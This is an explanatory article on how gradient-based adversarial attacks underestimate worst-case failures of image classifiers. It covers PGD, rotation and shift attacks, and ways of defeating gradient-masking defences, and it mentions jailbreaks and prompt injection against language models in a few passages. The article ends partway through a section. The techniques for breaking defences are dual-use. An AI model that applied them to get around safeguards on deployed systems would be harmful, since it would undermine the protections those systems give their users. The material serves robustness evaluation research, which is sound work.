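# When gradient-based attack search underestimates the worst-case failures of AI models

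## What an attack measures, and why gradients became the standard tool

An adversarial attack on an AI model is a search for an input that makes the model fail. Developers and outside researchers run these searches because ordinary tests measure a model's average performance, but some uses depend on its worst-case performance. For chatbots and other language models, this is usually called red teaming, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines as a structured effort, often with adversarial methods, to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. Many of these searches use calculus. A program calculates how each tiny change to the input would change the model's error, changes the input in the direction that increases the error, and repeats. This method takes little computation and has made many models fail, but it misses failures that a simpler search or a person can find.

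### Terms

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered so that a model misclassifies it or misbehaves. A typical example is a photograph whose pixels have changed too little for a person to notice, but which an image classifier now labels as something else. The tester has to define in advance the allowed set, which contains every input the attacker may use. For images, this is usually every picture in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount ε (epsilon). On MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28 handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, researchers commonly use ε = 0.1 or 0.3. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they use 8/255, about three per cent of the brightness range. Researchers choose these sizes so that the true label should stay the same throughout the set, according to Croce, Andriushchenko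 and colleagues in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers.

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model did on an example. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. It is zero when the model is certain of the right answer and grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. The gradient of the loss with respect to an input image has one entry per pixel, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel brightens. An attacker needs white-box access, meaning access to the model's architecture and parameters, to compute the gradient directly. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, which may be the model's score for every possible answer or just its answer.

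Language models read and write tokens, which are pieces of text (a word or part of one) from a fixed vocabulary. The model converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. One can take a derivative with respect to those numbers, even though nothing lies halfway between two tokens. A jailbreak is a prompt that a user uses to get around the developer's restrictions on the model. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an outsider's attempt to turn a system away from what its user wants, for example by making an assistant delete files or send out private data.

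### The maximum inside the average

Write x for a test example, y for its correct label and S(x) for the allowed set around x. Let fail(x′, y) be 1 if the model gets the input x′ wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The worst-case risk is then

R = average over test examples (x, y) of [ maximum of fail(x′, y) over all x′ in S(x) ]

Because R takes the maximum over S(x) before averaging, a single bad input in S(x), however rare, makes the example count as a failure. Robust accuracy, 1 − R, is the share of test examples that the model gets right for every input in S(x). Croce and colleagues note that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for networks with one layer. This means no known method handles every case without its running time growing impractically fast as the problem gets larger.

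An attack replaces the maximum with one candidate. Given x, it returns some input a(x), and as long as a(x) lies in S(x),

fail(a(x), y) ≤ maximum of fail(x′, y) over all x′ in S(x)

since a maximum is at least as large as each of the values it ranges over. Averaging over the test examples preserves the inequality. So the failure rate under any attack is a lower bound on the worst-case risk, and the accuracy that survives the attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Nothing in the argument depends on how the attack works. It does require that the verdict "fail" be correct. That is easy with image labels and harder with language models, where a person or another program has to judge the answer. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand, to make sure that none had merely fooled the scoring.

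Suppose a tester has ten images. Attack A breaks six of them, so robust accuracy on these ten is at most 40%. Attack B breaks only four, but one of them is an image that A didn't break. Together they break seven, so the weaker attack still improves the measurement by lowering the bound to 30%. Averaging the two success rates would give 50%, which is a worse estimate than A's 60% alone. True robust accuracy could be anywhere from zero to 30%.

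Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of three gradient attacks and one black-box search that counts an image as broken if any of the four breaks it. One well-known CIFAR-10 network had a published robust accuracy of 47.04%. The black-box search alone gave a figure of 53.10%, and the best single attack gave 44.28%. All four together gave 44.04%, because they broke 24 more of the 10,000 test images than the best single attack did.

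*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) points out that a random test sample gives an unbiased estimate of a model's ordinary risk, whereas a risk measured through an attack is biased downwards. Testing more images makes the estimate more precise but leaves it too low. An upper bound on the risk requires a certificate, which is a proof that no input in the allowed set causes a failure. Certificates exist for some models, but Croce and colleagues find that they often understate robustness by a wide margin.

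### Counting grid points

The obvious way to find a maximum is to try every point on a grid. If an attack has d adjustable quantities, each with range r, and the tester spaces the values h apart, the grid has about (r/h)^d points.

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) could test every combination on a grid of rotations and shifts because such an attack has only three parameters: an angle, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift. They used 31 angles, from −30 to +30 degrees in steps of two, and five values for each shift. This gave 31 × 5 × 5 = 775 pictures per test image, which a computer can check quickly.

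An attack on the pixels of an MNIST digit has 784 adjustable quantities. Even the coarsest possible grid, with only the darkest and the brightest permitted value for each pixel, has 2^784 points, or roughly 10^236. Refining a grid is just as lopsided. Halving the spacing multiplies the three-parameter grid by about eight and the pixel grid by another 2^784. (A grid search is itself only a bound, since a failure may lie between two grid points. With three parameters, though, the tester can make the gaps small.)

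### Projected gradient descent

Gradient attacks avoid the counting problem by not searching the whole set. One forward and one backward pass through the network give all 784 slopes at the current image. An attacker without gradients who nudged the pixels one at a time would need hundreds of queries at every step to get the same information.

Because fail is either 0 or 1, its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide a search. Attackers therefore maximize a surrogate loss, a differentiable stand-in for the failure, which is usually cross-entropy. But a higher loss doesn't always mean a failure. With ten classes, the model is certainly wrong when the correct label's probability is below 0.1 and certainly right when it is above 0.5. In between, the outcome depends on the probabilities of the other nine labels. If the correct label gets 0.40 on one picture and a wrong label gets 0.45,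 the model fails with a loss of 0.92. If the correct label gets 0.35 on another picture and the wrong labels share the rest evenly, the model is right, even though the loss is higher, at 1.05. A search that kept only the picture with the highest loss would keep the second and miss the failure.

NIST dates the use of gradients against neural networks to 2013, when two groups discovered it independently. An early fast version, the Fast Gradient Sign Method, takes a single step of size ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. It became the standard after *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used it both to train networks and to test them.

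1. Pick a random starting point in the allowed set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move every pixel up or down by a fixed step α accordingly.
4. Project: return any pixel that has moved further than ε from its original value to the limit, and keep all pixels within the valid brightness range.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of steps, then check whether the model is wrong. If it is right, start again from another random point while the search budget lasts.

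The next image is P(x + α · sign(g)), where x is the current image, g the gradient and P the projection. The method is called "descent" even though it climbs the loss, because it descends on the loss with its sign reversed. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 0.3, α = 0.01 and 40 steps. A pixel that began at 0.50 can then range from 0.20 to 0.80. If it has reached 0.795 and the gradient is positive, the step takes it to 0.805 and the projection lowers it to 0.80.

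Their own results show how much the search budget matters. Their MNIST network classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly. Accuracy fell to 95.6% under the one-step method, 93.2% under PGD with 40 steps and one start, and 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 starts. These figures are all valid upper bounds on the network's robust accuracy, but only the lowest is of much use. The number of steps is a poor guide to an attack's strength, however. Croce and Hein found that the loss tends to level off after a few iterations and that the result depends heavily on the step size.

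### Why researchers came to trust it

PGD climbs to a local peak, and a loss defined over hundreds or thousands of pixels could have many peaks of very different heights. The result of each run could then depend heavily on where it started. Mądry and colleagues tested this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The peaks it reached were about as far apart as random points in the allowed set, but their heights were nearly the same, with no outliers. The group conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find much higher peaks. Engstrom and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on the PGD paper, wrote that gradient methods consistently come close to the worst case for small pixel changes but not for rotations.

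The evidence was good, but it came from the same method it was meant to validate. Mądry and colleagues said that isolated, much higher peaks might exist. A run reaches a peak only if it starts in that peak's basin, the region from which the climb leads there. If a basin fills one millionth of the allowed set, there is about a 90% chance that 100,000 random starts will all miss it. Such tiny fractions are normal in high dimensions. For a digit image with 784 pixels, the part of the set in which every pixel lies in the upper half of its range fills only one part in 2^784.

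For small networks, a solver can independently check how many failures an attack misses. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) applies this check to networks whose units are each either off or linear, a design many networks share. The solver treats such a network as a set of linear constraints plus on/off switches, rules out whole groups of switch settings by proof, and ends with either a failing image or a proof that none exists in the allowed set. For one MNIST network at ε = 0.1, PGD found failures on 4.11% of the test images, and the true figure was 4.38%. For a network of the same design, trained and tested at ε = 0.4, PGD found failures on 39.22% and the solver on 48.98%. That second network misread 26.13% of the digits with no alteration. Of the images it misread only when altered, PGD missed roughly two in five. PGD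 did worst where the nearest failing image lay close to the edge of the allowed set.

*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) describes a case in which PGD, with 200 steps and ten restarts, failed to make a network misclassify a handwritten eight. Under the same limit of ε = 0.1, an exact solver found a version in a corner of the allowed set that the network classified as a two. So PGD was about as reliable as believed for small pixel changes but less so for larger ones, at least on networks small enough to check. Exact solvers do not scale to large models, so testers of those models usually have only attacks to rely on.

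Nasr and colleagues write that in most of computer security, people devise the best attacks, using software as an aid. Adversarial images were an exception, because a short program that needed little compute broke defences far more effectively than any human could. Researchers then used the same approach on language models. But an attack can't change text in small steps, and it can't try every possibility either, because with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix can take more than 10^89 forms. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks on language models unreliable, and report that expert humans routinely outdo automated attacks.

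An attack that finds no failures may have missed them. Uesato and colleagues define a model's obscurity to an attack as its true worst-case risk minus the risk that the attack measured. A model with no failures has zero obscurity. A model has the highest possible obscurity if it fails somewhere in the allowed set of every test example and the attack finds none of these failures. The measured failure rate is zero in both cases, so it can't show whether the model is robust or the search was weak. Some models reach the highest obscurity because their gradients are masked, meaning absent or misleading.

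## Rotated and shifted images: a correct gradient on a rugged loss

Gradient search can also miss failures when the gradient is correct. A gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest from the current input, but no information about the loss further away. If the loss is rugged, with many local peaks or flat stretches, a search that always climbs can stop on a low peak, at an input the model still gets right. Rotated and shifted images are the clearest example, because a tester can also try a grid of rotations and shifts and count the failures the search missed. Engstrom and colleagues did this in a paper first circulated in 2017 and published in its final form in 2019.

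### Three adjustable numbers

The attacker chooses an angle θ, a horizontal shift s and a vertical shift t. The program then moves the pixel at position (u, v), counted from the centre of the picture, to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + s

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + t

With an angle of 30 degrees and no shift, the pixel at (10, 0) moves to about (8.7, 5). That point falls between the pixels of the new picture, so the program blends neighbouring pixels in proportion to how close they are. It fills any empty corners with black. Because the blend changes gradually as the picture turns, the loss has a slope with respect to the angle, and the chain rule gives it:

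dL/dθ = sum over all pixels of (∂L/∂p) × (dp/dθ)

Here L is the loss and p is the brightness of one pixel. The first factor is the pixel gradient that PGD normally uses, and the second is the rate at which that pixel's brightness changes as the image rotates. The slopes for the two shifts are computed the same way. All three are true slopes of the loss, unlike a masked gradient.

Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction and shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width. The shift limit was three pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Changes this small don't alter the correct label.

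They searched this allowed set in three ways. The gradient search started from a random combination of angle and shifts and took 200 PGD steps on the three numbers, each step one hundredth of the parameter's range. The grid search tried the 775 combinations described earlier. The random search drew ten combinations and kept the one on which the model did worst. Grid and random search need only the model's outputs. They also measured accuracy after a single random draw, which is useful because the gradient search starts from one. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of eight of their networks under each search.

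| Network | Unaltered images | One random draw | Gradient search | Ten random draws | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard training | 99.31 | 94.23 | 79.84 | 73.32 | 26.02 |
| MNIST, trained on pixel attacks | 98.65 | 88.02 | 81.23 | 51.18 | 1.20 |
| MNIST, trained on random rotations and shifts | 99.53 | 99.35 | 98.78 | 98.33 | 95.79 |
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 92.62 | 60.93 | 62.69 | 20.13 | 2.80 |
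| CIFAR-10, trained on pixel attacks | 80.21 | 58.33 | 33.24 | 19.38 | 6.02 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on random rotations and shifts | 90.02 | 90.92 | 85.92 | 79.92 | 58.92 |
| ImageNet, standard training | 75.96 | 63.39 | 63.12 | 47.83 | 31.42 |
| ImageNet, trained on random rotations and shifts | 65.96 | 68.60 | 66.05 | 50.62 | 32.90 |

A tester who used only the gradient search would have reported that the standard CIFAR-10 network resists rotations and shifts on 63% of images, when the true figure is below 3%. Ten random draws broke more images than the gradient search on all 13 networks that the group compared, including the five not shown here.

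The ImageNet network trained on random rotations and shifts had an accuracy of 66.05% under gradient search, slightly higher than its 65.96% on unaltered photographs. The allowed set includes the unaltered photograph (zero rotation, zero shift), so robust accuracy can't exceed 65.96%, and testing without an attack would have given a slightly tighter upper bound. Grid search lowered the bound to 32.90%.

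The difference between the "one random draw" and "gradient search" columns is roughly what the gradient steps contributed. They lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points on the standard MNIST network and by 0.3 points on the standard ImageNet network. On the standard CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 1.8 points higher after 200 gradient steps than after a single random draw. Some of that increase may be chance, since the two measurements used separate draws, but the steps did not make the attack on that network any stronger.

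Networks still fail on rotated and shifted pictures when no part of the picture leaves the frame. Engstrom and colleagues placed each picture on a larger black canvas, so that rotation could not cut off its corners, and trained new networks on the padded pictures. The grid search still reduced accuracy to 6.55% on CIFAR-10 and 15.38% on ImageNet. Many failures require both a rotation and a shift. On the standard CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 24.71% under a grid of rotations alone, 66.17% under a grid of shifts alone, and 2.80% under a grid that combined them.

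### Reversed rankings

Gradient search can also rank networks in the wrong order, because it misses a larger share of failures on some networks than on others. Two networks in the table were trained on images that PGD had altered within a small limit per pixel, which researchers call L-infinity adversarial training. Under gradient search, the MNIST version looks slightly more robust to rotation than the standard network, with 81.23% accuracy against 79.84%. Under the grid, it fails on almost every digit, with 1.20% accuracy against 26.02%, so a developer who relied on the gradient attack would have picked the less robust network.

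On CIFAR-10 the error is in the opposite direction. The network trained on pixel attacks scores 29 points below the standard one under gradient search (33.24% against 62.69%), but slightly above it under the grid (6.02% against 2.80%). So a tester couldn't correct for the error by always lowering the scores of networks trained one way.

The single-draw column suggests why. On CIFAR-10, the climb lowered the accuracy of the network trained on pixel attacks by 25 points and didn't lower the standard network's at all. On MNIST, it lowered accuracy by 7 points for the network trained on pixel attacks and 14 for the standard one. Both times, the network that looked worse was the one on which the climb had made more progress. The attack's result depended at least as much on how easy the loss is to climb as on how many images have a failure.

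The 13 networks cover three datasets and form 22 pairs that share a dataset. Gradient search ranks five of these pairs in the opposite order from the grid, while ten random draws reverse only one. Two of the five reversals could be noise, because the networks are less than half a point apart under gradient search, but the gaps in the other three are too large for that.

*A Rotation and a Translation Suffice*, a workshop paper by Engstrom, Schmidt and colleagues from the same group, reports a similar case. It tested two MNIST networks from the original PGD work. Under gradient search, the network trained on pixel attacks kept 73.61% accuracy and the standard one 63.78%, an apparent advantage of ten points. A grid search over 4,900 combinations of angle and shift, with 100 angles and one-pixel steps, reduced their accuracy to 0.00% and 0.01%, respectively.

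Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, found the same weakness in networks they had trained to withstand rotations and shifts. They compared three training methods on CIFAR-10. The third method came last under the gradient attack, where the accuracies were 88.84%, 89.87% and 88.15%, but first by about eight points under the grid search, where they were 64.26%, 69.74% and 77.72%. On the other two datasets, the methods ranked in the same order under both attacks, but their accuracies still differed. One CIFAR-100 network had an accuracy of 65.01% under the gradient attack and 33.40% under the grid search.

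However, the same group found gradients useful for training. It compared two CIFAR-10 networks, both trained with an added penalty for changing the answer when the image is rotated. The network trained on transformations found by five gradient steps reached 77.72% accuracy under the grid search, while the one trained on the worst of 20 random draws reached 76.72%. A robustness test needs the worst case for each image, but a search can supply good training examples without finding it.

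### Why the climb stops

To find the cause, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss for a few randomly chosen images as the angle and horizontal shift varied. The peaks were nearly equal in height for pixel attacks, but the plots for rotations and shifts show many low local peaks. Gradient ascent stops when it reaches one of these, because every small change of angle or shift lowers the loss.

The loss on MNIST has fewer such peaks but large flat regions. Cross-entropy is nearly flat wherever the network gives the correct label a probability close to 1. If that probability is 0.9999, the loss is about 0.0001, and it won't rise noticeably until the probability drops noticeably. A search in the middle of such a region has almost no slope to follow, even if rotating the image another ten degrees would make the network fail.

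For 50 random ImageNet photographs, the group also marked every angle at which the network was wrong. The failing angles fall into separate ranges, so a network may get a picture right at one angle, wrong at the next, and right again a few degrees later. Yang and colleagues charted 100 CIFAR-10 images the same way and also found fragmented ranges, more so for some training methods than for others.

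Suppose a model fails on a picture only when it is rotated by between 20 and 22 degrees, and the loss also has low peaks at −12, 3 and 14 degrees. A search that starts at 0 degrees climbs to the peak at 3 and stops there, even though the gradient is correct at every step. The steps are also long enough, since 200 steps of the size the group used add up to at least the full range of angles.

Gradient search does worse with three adjustable numbers than with 784. The workshop paper conjectured that this is because three dimensions are so few. The search gets stuck at a point where no direction increases the loss, and such a point is less likely with hundreds of directions than with three. The paper didn't test this intuition.

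Gradient search can also do poorly on image changes other than rotation. Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang, in *Beyond Lp Norms*, studied 24 image changes, including blur, contrast, fog and snow, and reported "very limited success" with gradients. They plotted jagged loss curves for one ImageNet photograph under all five changes they showed, among them perspective, contrast and cloud. One photograph is weak evidence, but the group abandoned gradients and used the worst of 50 random draws instead. Averaged over the 24 attacks, this lowered the accuracy of an ordinary ImageNet network from 68.4% to 21.4%.

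### Budget and restarts

The grid search tried 775 pictures and the gradient search took 200 steps, so the grid search may simply have used more computation. However, each gradient step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, while a grid point needs only a forward pass. Engstrom and colleagues' training times allow a rough estimate of how much computation a backward pass takes. Training on the worst of ten random draws took about six times as long as ordinary training. It requires ten forward passes and one backward pass per image, while ordinary training requires one of each, which implies that the two kinds of pass take about the same amount of computation.

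On this estimate, 200 gradient steps take as much compute as 400 forward passes. The grid took about twice as much as the gradient search, and ten random draws took a fortieth as much. Ten draws also beat the gradient search on every network, so the grid's extra compute can't explain the gap.

A better objection is that the gradient search had only one starting point while the random search had ten. Testers normally restart PGD several times, and a few more starts might have found the missing failures. Let b be the share of starting points from which the climb ends in a failure. One start misses with probability 1 − b, and k independent starts all miss with probability (1 − b)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is

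P = 1 − (1 − b)^k

If b is 0.1, one start succeeds 10% of the time, and at least one of ten starts succeeds 65% of the time. To reach 99%, the tester needs 44 starts, the smallest k for which (0.9)^k is at most 0.01. If b is 0.01, the tester needs 459.

So restarts do work, but they take a lot of computation. At 400 forward passes per start, 44 starts take 17,600 passes for a single image, while searching the whole grid takes 775. For an image with b = 0.01, restarts take more than 180,000 passes.

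The formula also applies to plain random draws, with b replaced by q, the share of the allowed set on which the model fails. A random draw takes one pass instead of 400. When both shares are small, the chance of success is roughly proportional to the number of tries. With the same number of passes, a gradient search therefore beats random draws only if the region from which the climb leads to a failure (b) is more than about 400 times as large as the failing region (q).

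The measured averages are far from that. On the standard MNIST network, one random draw produced an error on 5.8% of images, and one climb from a random start produced an error on 20.2%. The climb succeeded 3.5 times as often but took about 400 times as much computation. On the standard CIFAR-10 network, the extra computation did not raise the success rate.

These figures are averages over images that differ widely. One random draw broke 39% of the standard CIFAR-10 network's images. If every image had had the same 39% chance of failing, ten draws would have left only 0.7% unbroken, but they left 20.13%. Many images must therefore fail on only a small part of the allowed set. For these images, the climb might be worth the computation. The same reasoning explains why gradients do so well on pixels. With 784 adjustable numbers, the failing region can be so small a part of the allowed set that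 random draws would practically never land in it, while a climb from almost anywhere may lead there.

The objection is right that comparing one start with ten draws is unfair. A gradient search with ten random starts would break at least as many images as ten random draws if it also checked its starting points, because those are themselves ten random draws. But on a loss this rugged, most of the improvement would come from the starting points rather than the gradient.

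### Whether the grid misses failures

Engstrom and colleagues spaced the shifts in their grid 1.5 pixels apart on the small images and 12 pixels apart on ImageNet. This spacing is coarse for a loss with narrow peaks, so some failures may lie between the grid points.

Yang and colleagues tested this by comparing the 775-point grid with a finer grid of 7,500 combinations (10 by 10 shifts and 75 angles) on nine networks, three for each of three datasets. The finer grid lowered accuracy by another 0.4 to 0.8 points on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and by 1.3 to 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The coarse grid had therefore missed some failures, but far fewer than the gradient search, which had overestimated accuracy by tens of points on similar networks.

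All nine of these networks were trained against rotations and shifts, so the result may not hold for ordinary networks. On MNIST, one standard network had 0.01% accuracy under the workshop paper's 4,900-point grid, while another had 26.02% under the later 775-point grid. The two networks had different designs and differed in accuracy under a single random rotation and shift, so the finer spacing may explain only part of the gap.

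A search can also use earlier results to choose where to test next. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, treat the allowed rotations, shifts and changes of size as a box. Their program, GeoRobust, needs no gradients. It tests the centre of the box, cuts the box into thirds, tests the new centres, and keeps cutting boxes that are still large or look promising. Because every box eventually gets cut, the search can't get stuck permanently at a low peak. If the loss has no sudden jumps, the search gets as close as desired to the worst case after finitely many tests. GeoRobust took a few seconds per image on a standard ImageNet network. It also estimates how much worse the loss could still be, but this estimate isn't a certificate because it relies on the slopes measured so far.

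### Poses of three-dimensional objects

With more adjustable numbers, grids become less practical and gradients may become more useful. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered 30 three-dimensional objects, such as a school bus and a fire truck, in arbitrary poses, each set by three numbers for rotation and three for position. Google's Inception-v3 classifier recognised the objects well in their usual poses, but for the median object it was right in only 3.09% of random ones. Some of these poses were extreme, for example with a bus upside down or very close to the camera, but small changes often caused errors too. For poses that the classifier got right, the typical change in pitch that produced an error was about eight degrees.

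Almost any search would find an error here, so the group compared search methods on the harder task of making the classifier give one particular wrong label. In the median case, random search succeeded in 78% of trials. A gradient search that estimated its slopes by nudging each number up and down succeeded in 92%. A third search, which took its slopes from a differentiable renderer (a graphics program that can calculate derivatives), succeeded in 32%.

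The 92% result shows that gradient search doesn't always do worse than random search on rugged losses, but two details of the experiment affect the comparison. Every run began from the best of a set of random poses, so the search started in a promising place. The group also gave each method 100 steps, but a gradient step required more rendering. The program represented each angle by its sine and cosine, so the gradient search had nine numbers to nudge and rendered 18 pictures per step. After the common start, it rendered 1,800 pictures, while the random search rendered only 100.

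By the restart formula, if one random run succeeds with probability 0.78, two independent runs succeed with probability 1 − 0.22², or 95%. Including the roughly 300 pictures each run uses to choose its starting pose, two random runs need about 800 pictures and one gradient run needs about 2,100. Random search was therefore at least as good at hitting the target for the number of pictures it used. But gradient search produced more confident errors, with a median probability of 0.41 for the target label, compared with 0.29 for random search. Random search seems to have been good at finding the right region, and the gradient at improving a pose once there.

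The search behind the 32% figure suffered from a poor gradient as well as a rugged loss. Alcorn and colleagues describe the gradients from the differentiable renderer as surprisingly noisy. They also warn that this renderer's lighting and image quality differed from those of the ordinary renderer, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the other two.

### Current models

Small rotations and shifts still affect newer vision models. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that answers questions about pictures. Shifting the picture changed the answer in 6.2% of trials, but 16.8% of pictures had at least one shift that changed it. For rotations, the figures were 12.2% and 16.6%. The second figure in each pair is closer to a worst-case failure rate, and for shifts it is nearly three times the first.

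A changed answer isn't always a failure. The model got only 61.7% of the unaltered questions right, and of the changes caused by shifts, 694 turned a right answer into a wrong one and 618 did the opposite. The group also tried only a limited set of shifts and rotations for each picture, so a more thorough search could only add to the number of changed answers. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) reports this effect for CLIP, a widely used model that links pictures with text. The more JPEG compression settings the test sampled, the more instability it measured in the model's internal description of a picture.

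Nugent and Deng (2026), in *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, searched much larger sets. Their programs generate whole scenes from 13 to 69 numbers that control the furniture, the room, the lighting or a person's pose. A grid search is impractical at this size. Five values for each of 13 numbers make 1.2 billion scenes, which would take about 16 days just to render at the reported 870 scenes per second. With 69 numbers, there would be more than 10^48 scenes.

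They used black-box search instead, with up to 150 million queries across all the models they compared. One of their methods keeps a cloud of candidate scenes and repeatedly moves it towards those the model does worst on. During training, they run several clouds at once and regularly restart the least successful, to avoid getting stuck on local peaks. They found severe failures in leading pretrained vision models, even though the scenes look simple. They didn't run a gradient attack for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show how many of these failures such an attack would have missed.

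Nugent and Deng point out that random sampling would eventually get as close as desired to the worst scene, but that there is no limit on how long this could take. Without knowing how quickly the error can change between neighbouring scenes, they can't tell whether a search has finished. So they report the worst error their procedure found, and claim only that one model did better than another under that procedure.

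## Masked gradients: models that mislead the search

For rotated images, the gradient is correct, but the loss has too many low peaks. With some models, the gradient itself is absent, close to zero, noisy or wrong, even though failures lie a short distance from the original input. Researchers call this a masked gradient. A tester who relies on PGD will report a high robust accuracy for such a model, but the model is no safer, because an attacker who searches in another way still finds the failures.

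Much of the research on masking dates from 2017 to 2020, when many groups published defences for image classifiers and other groups broke them. Testers have since adopted most of the remedies, but new cases of masking still appear.

### A one-pixel example

Suppose a model looks at a single pixel, with a brightness x between 0 and 1, and answers "bright" if x is above 0.55. The probability it gives to "bright" is

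p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − 0.55)))

where k sets how steeply the probability rises. The original pixel is 0.57, the correct answer is "bright", and the attacker may change the pixel by up to 0.1. Every value from 0.47 to just under 0.55 is therefore a failure.

The cross-entropy loss is −ln p, and its slope is −k(1 − p). With k = 10, the slope at the original pixel is about −4.5, so PGD darkens the pixel and soon finds a failure. With k = 10,000, the model's answers are the same as before for every pixel value, but the slope is now about −10^−83. The smallest positive number that standard 32-bit arithmetic can hold is about 10^−45, so the computer stores the slope as zero and PGD doesn't move. (A random starting point would help here, because 40% of the allowed values are failures. In a real image, failures usually fill far too small a part of the allowed set for that.)

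A rounding step has the same effect. If k is 10 again and the program rounds the pixel to the nearest tenth before passing it to the model, 0.57 becomes 0.6. A tiny change to the pixel doesn't change the rounded value, so the slope is exactly zero. But 0.54, only 0.03 away, rounds to 0.5, which the model gets wrong.

### Masking by accident

Masking can happen unintentionally. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) found it in ordinary, undefended image classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a scanned ballot. They ran PGD on 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles that a ResNet-20, a common type of network, had classified correctly. The gradient at the first step was exactly zero for all 1,000. A simple linear classifier had no zero gradients on the same kind of image.

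As in the example, the task is so easy that the network gives the right answer a probability that the computer rounds to 1, and the rounding removes the slope. Some of the networks still had an accuracy above zero when the attack could change the pixels without limit, although a working attack would have reduced it to zero. A tester could easily have mistaken the attack's failure for robustness, and in a close election even a 5% attack success rate can change the winner.

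### Three kinds of masking and their remedies

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied the defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They use "obfuscated gradients" to mean masking that a defence's design makes unavoidable, rather than masking that a network learns during training. They distinguish three kinds by cause and give a remedy for each.

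Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect because the defence contains a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding or JPEG compression, or because the arithmetic is unstable. To get around this, the attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass and replaces the troublesome step with a smooth stand-in on the backward pass, when the program computes the gradient. In the rounding example, the stand-in treats rounding as if it left the pixel unchanged. At the rounded value of 0.6, the slope is about −3.8, so the attack darkens the pixel. Three steps of 0.01 take it to 0.54, where the model fails. The stand-in must be used only on the backward pass, because when the group used it on both passes, the attack worked much less well or not at all.

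One defence of this kind, thermometer encoding, turns each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its developers combined it with adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images, and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The stand-in attack reduced this to 30%. Adversarial training alone gives roughly 50%, so the encoding made the network less robust. The developers had trained the network on images from an attack that the masking weakened, so it never learned to resist a stronger one.

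Defences that use chance produce random gradients. One such defence resizes each picture to a random size and surrounds it with a random amount of black padding. A gradient computed for one size and position may be wrong for the next. Attackers can address this by averaging the gradients over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation. The defence's developers had tested it against a small fixed set of sizes and positions, and dismissed a broader attack as computationally impossible. The model kept 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack. Athalye and colleagues used averaging to reduce this to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten.

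Vanishing and exploding gradients come from defences that process the input many times, for example by repeatedly adjusting a picture to remove suspicious details. The chain rule multiplies one factor for each round, so the gradient can become too small or too large to be of any use to a search. A hundred factors of 0.5 multiply to about 10^−30, and a hundred factors of 1.5 multiply to about 4 × 10^17.

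The remedy is to search over a different variable. If g is the clean-up step, the attacker looks for a function h such that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z, and searches over z. Every candidate picture then passes through the clean-up unchanged, so the attacker can leave the clean-up out of the calculation. Defense-GAN, for instance, replaces each picture with a similar one that an image generator can produce. The group searched among the generator's pictures and found some that the classifier got wrong. But Defense-GAN's clean-up was imperfect and altered these pictures, which a perfect one would have left unchanged. The group used a stand-in gradient instead, and that attack succeeded on only 45% of images.

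Seven of the nine defences in the study relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely, reducing their accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and partially broke the seventh, Defense-GAN. One of the six had been proposed only as a way to detect altered images. The two defences that didn't mask their gradients both used adversarial training, and the group couldn't reduce their accuracy below what the developers had reported.

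### Searches that use no gradients

A search that uses only the model's outputs can find failures that a masked gradient hides. Uesato and colleagues used a method from 1992 called SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), which estimates the slope by comparing the loss at two points some distance apart. The program draws a random list v with one entry per pixel, each +1 or −1, and computes

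g = v × [L(x + δv) − L(x − δv)] / (2δ)

where L is the loss and δ the size of the nudge. It averages g over many random lists and then takes a step, as PGD does.

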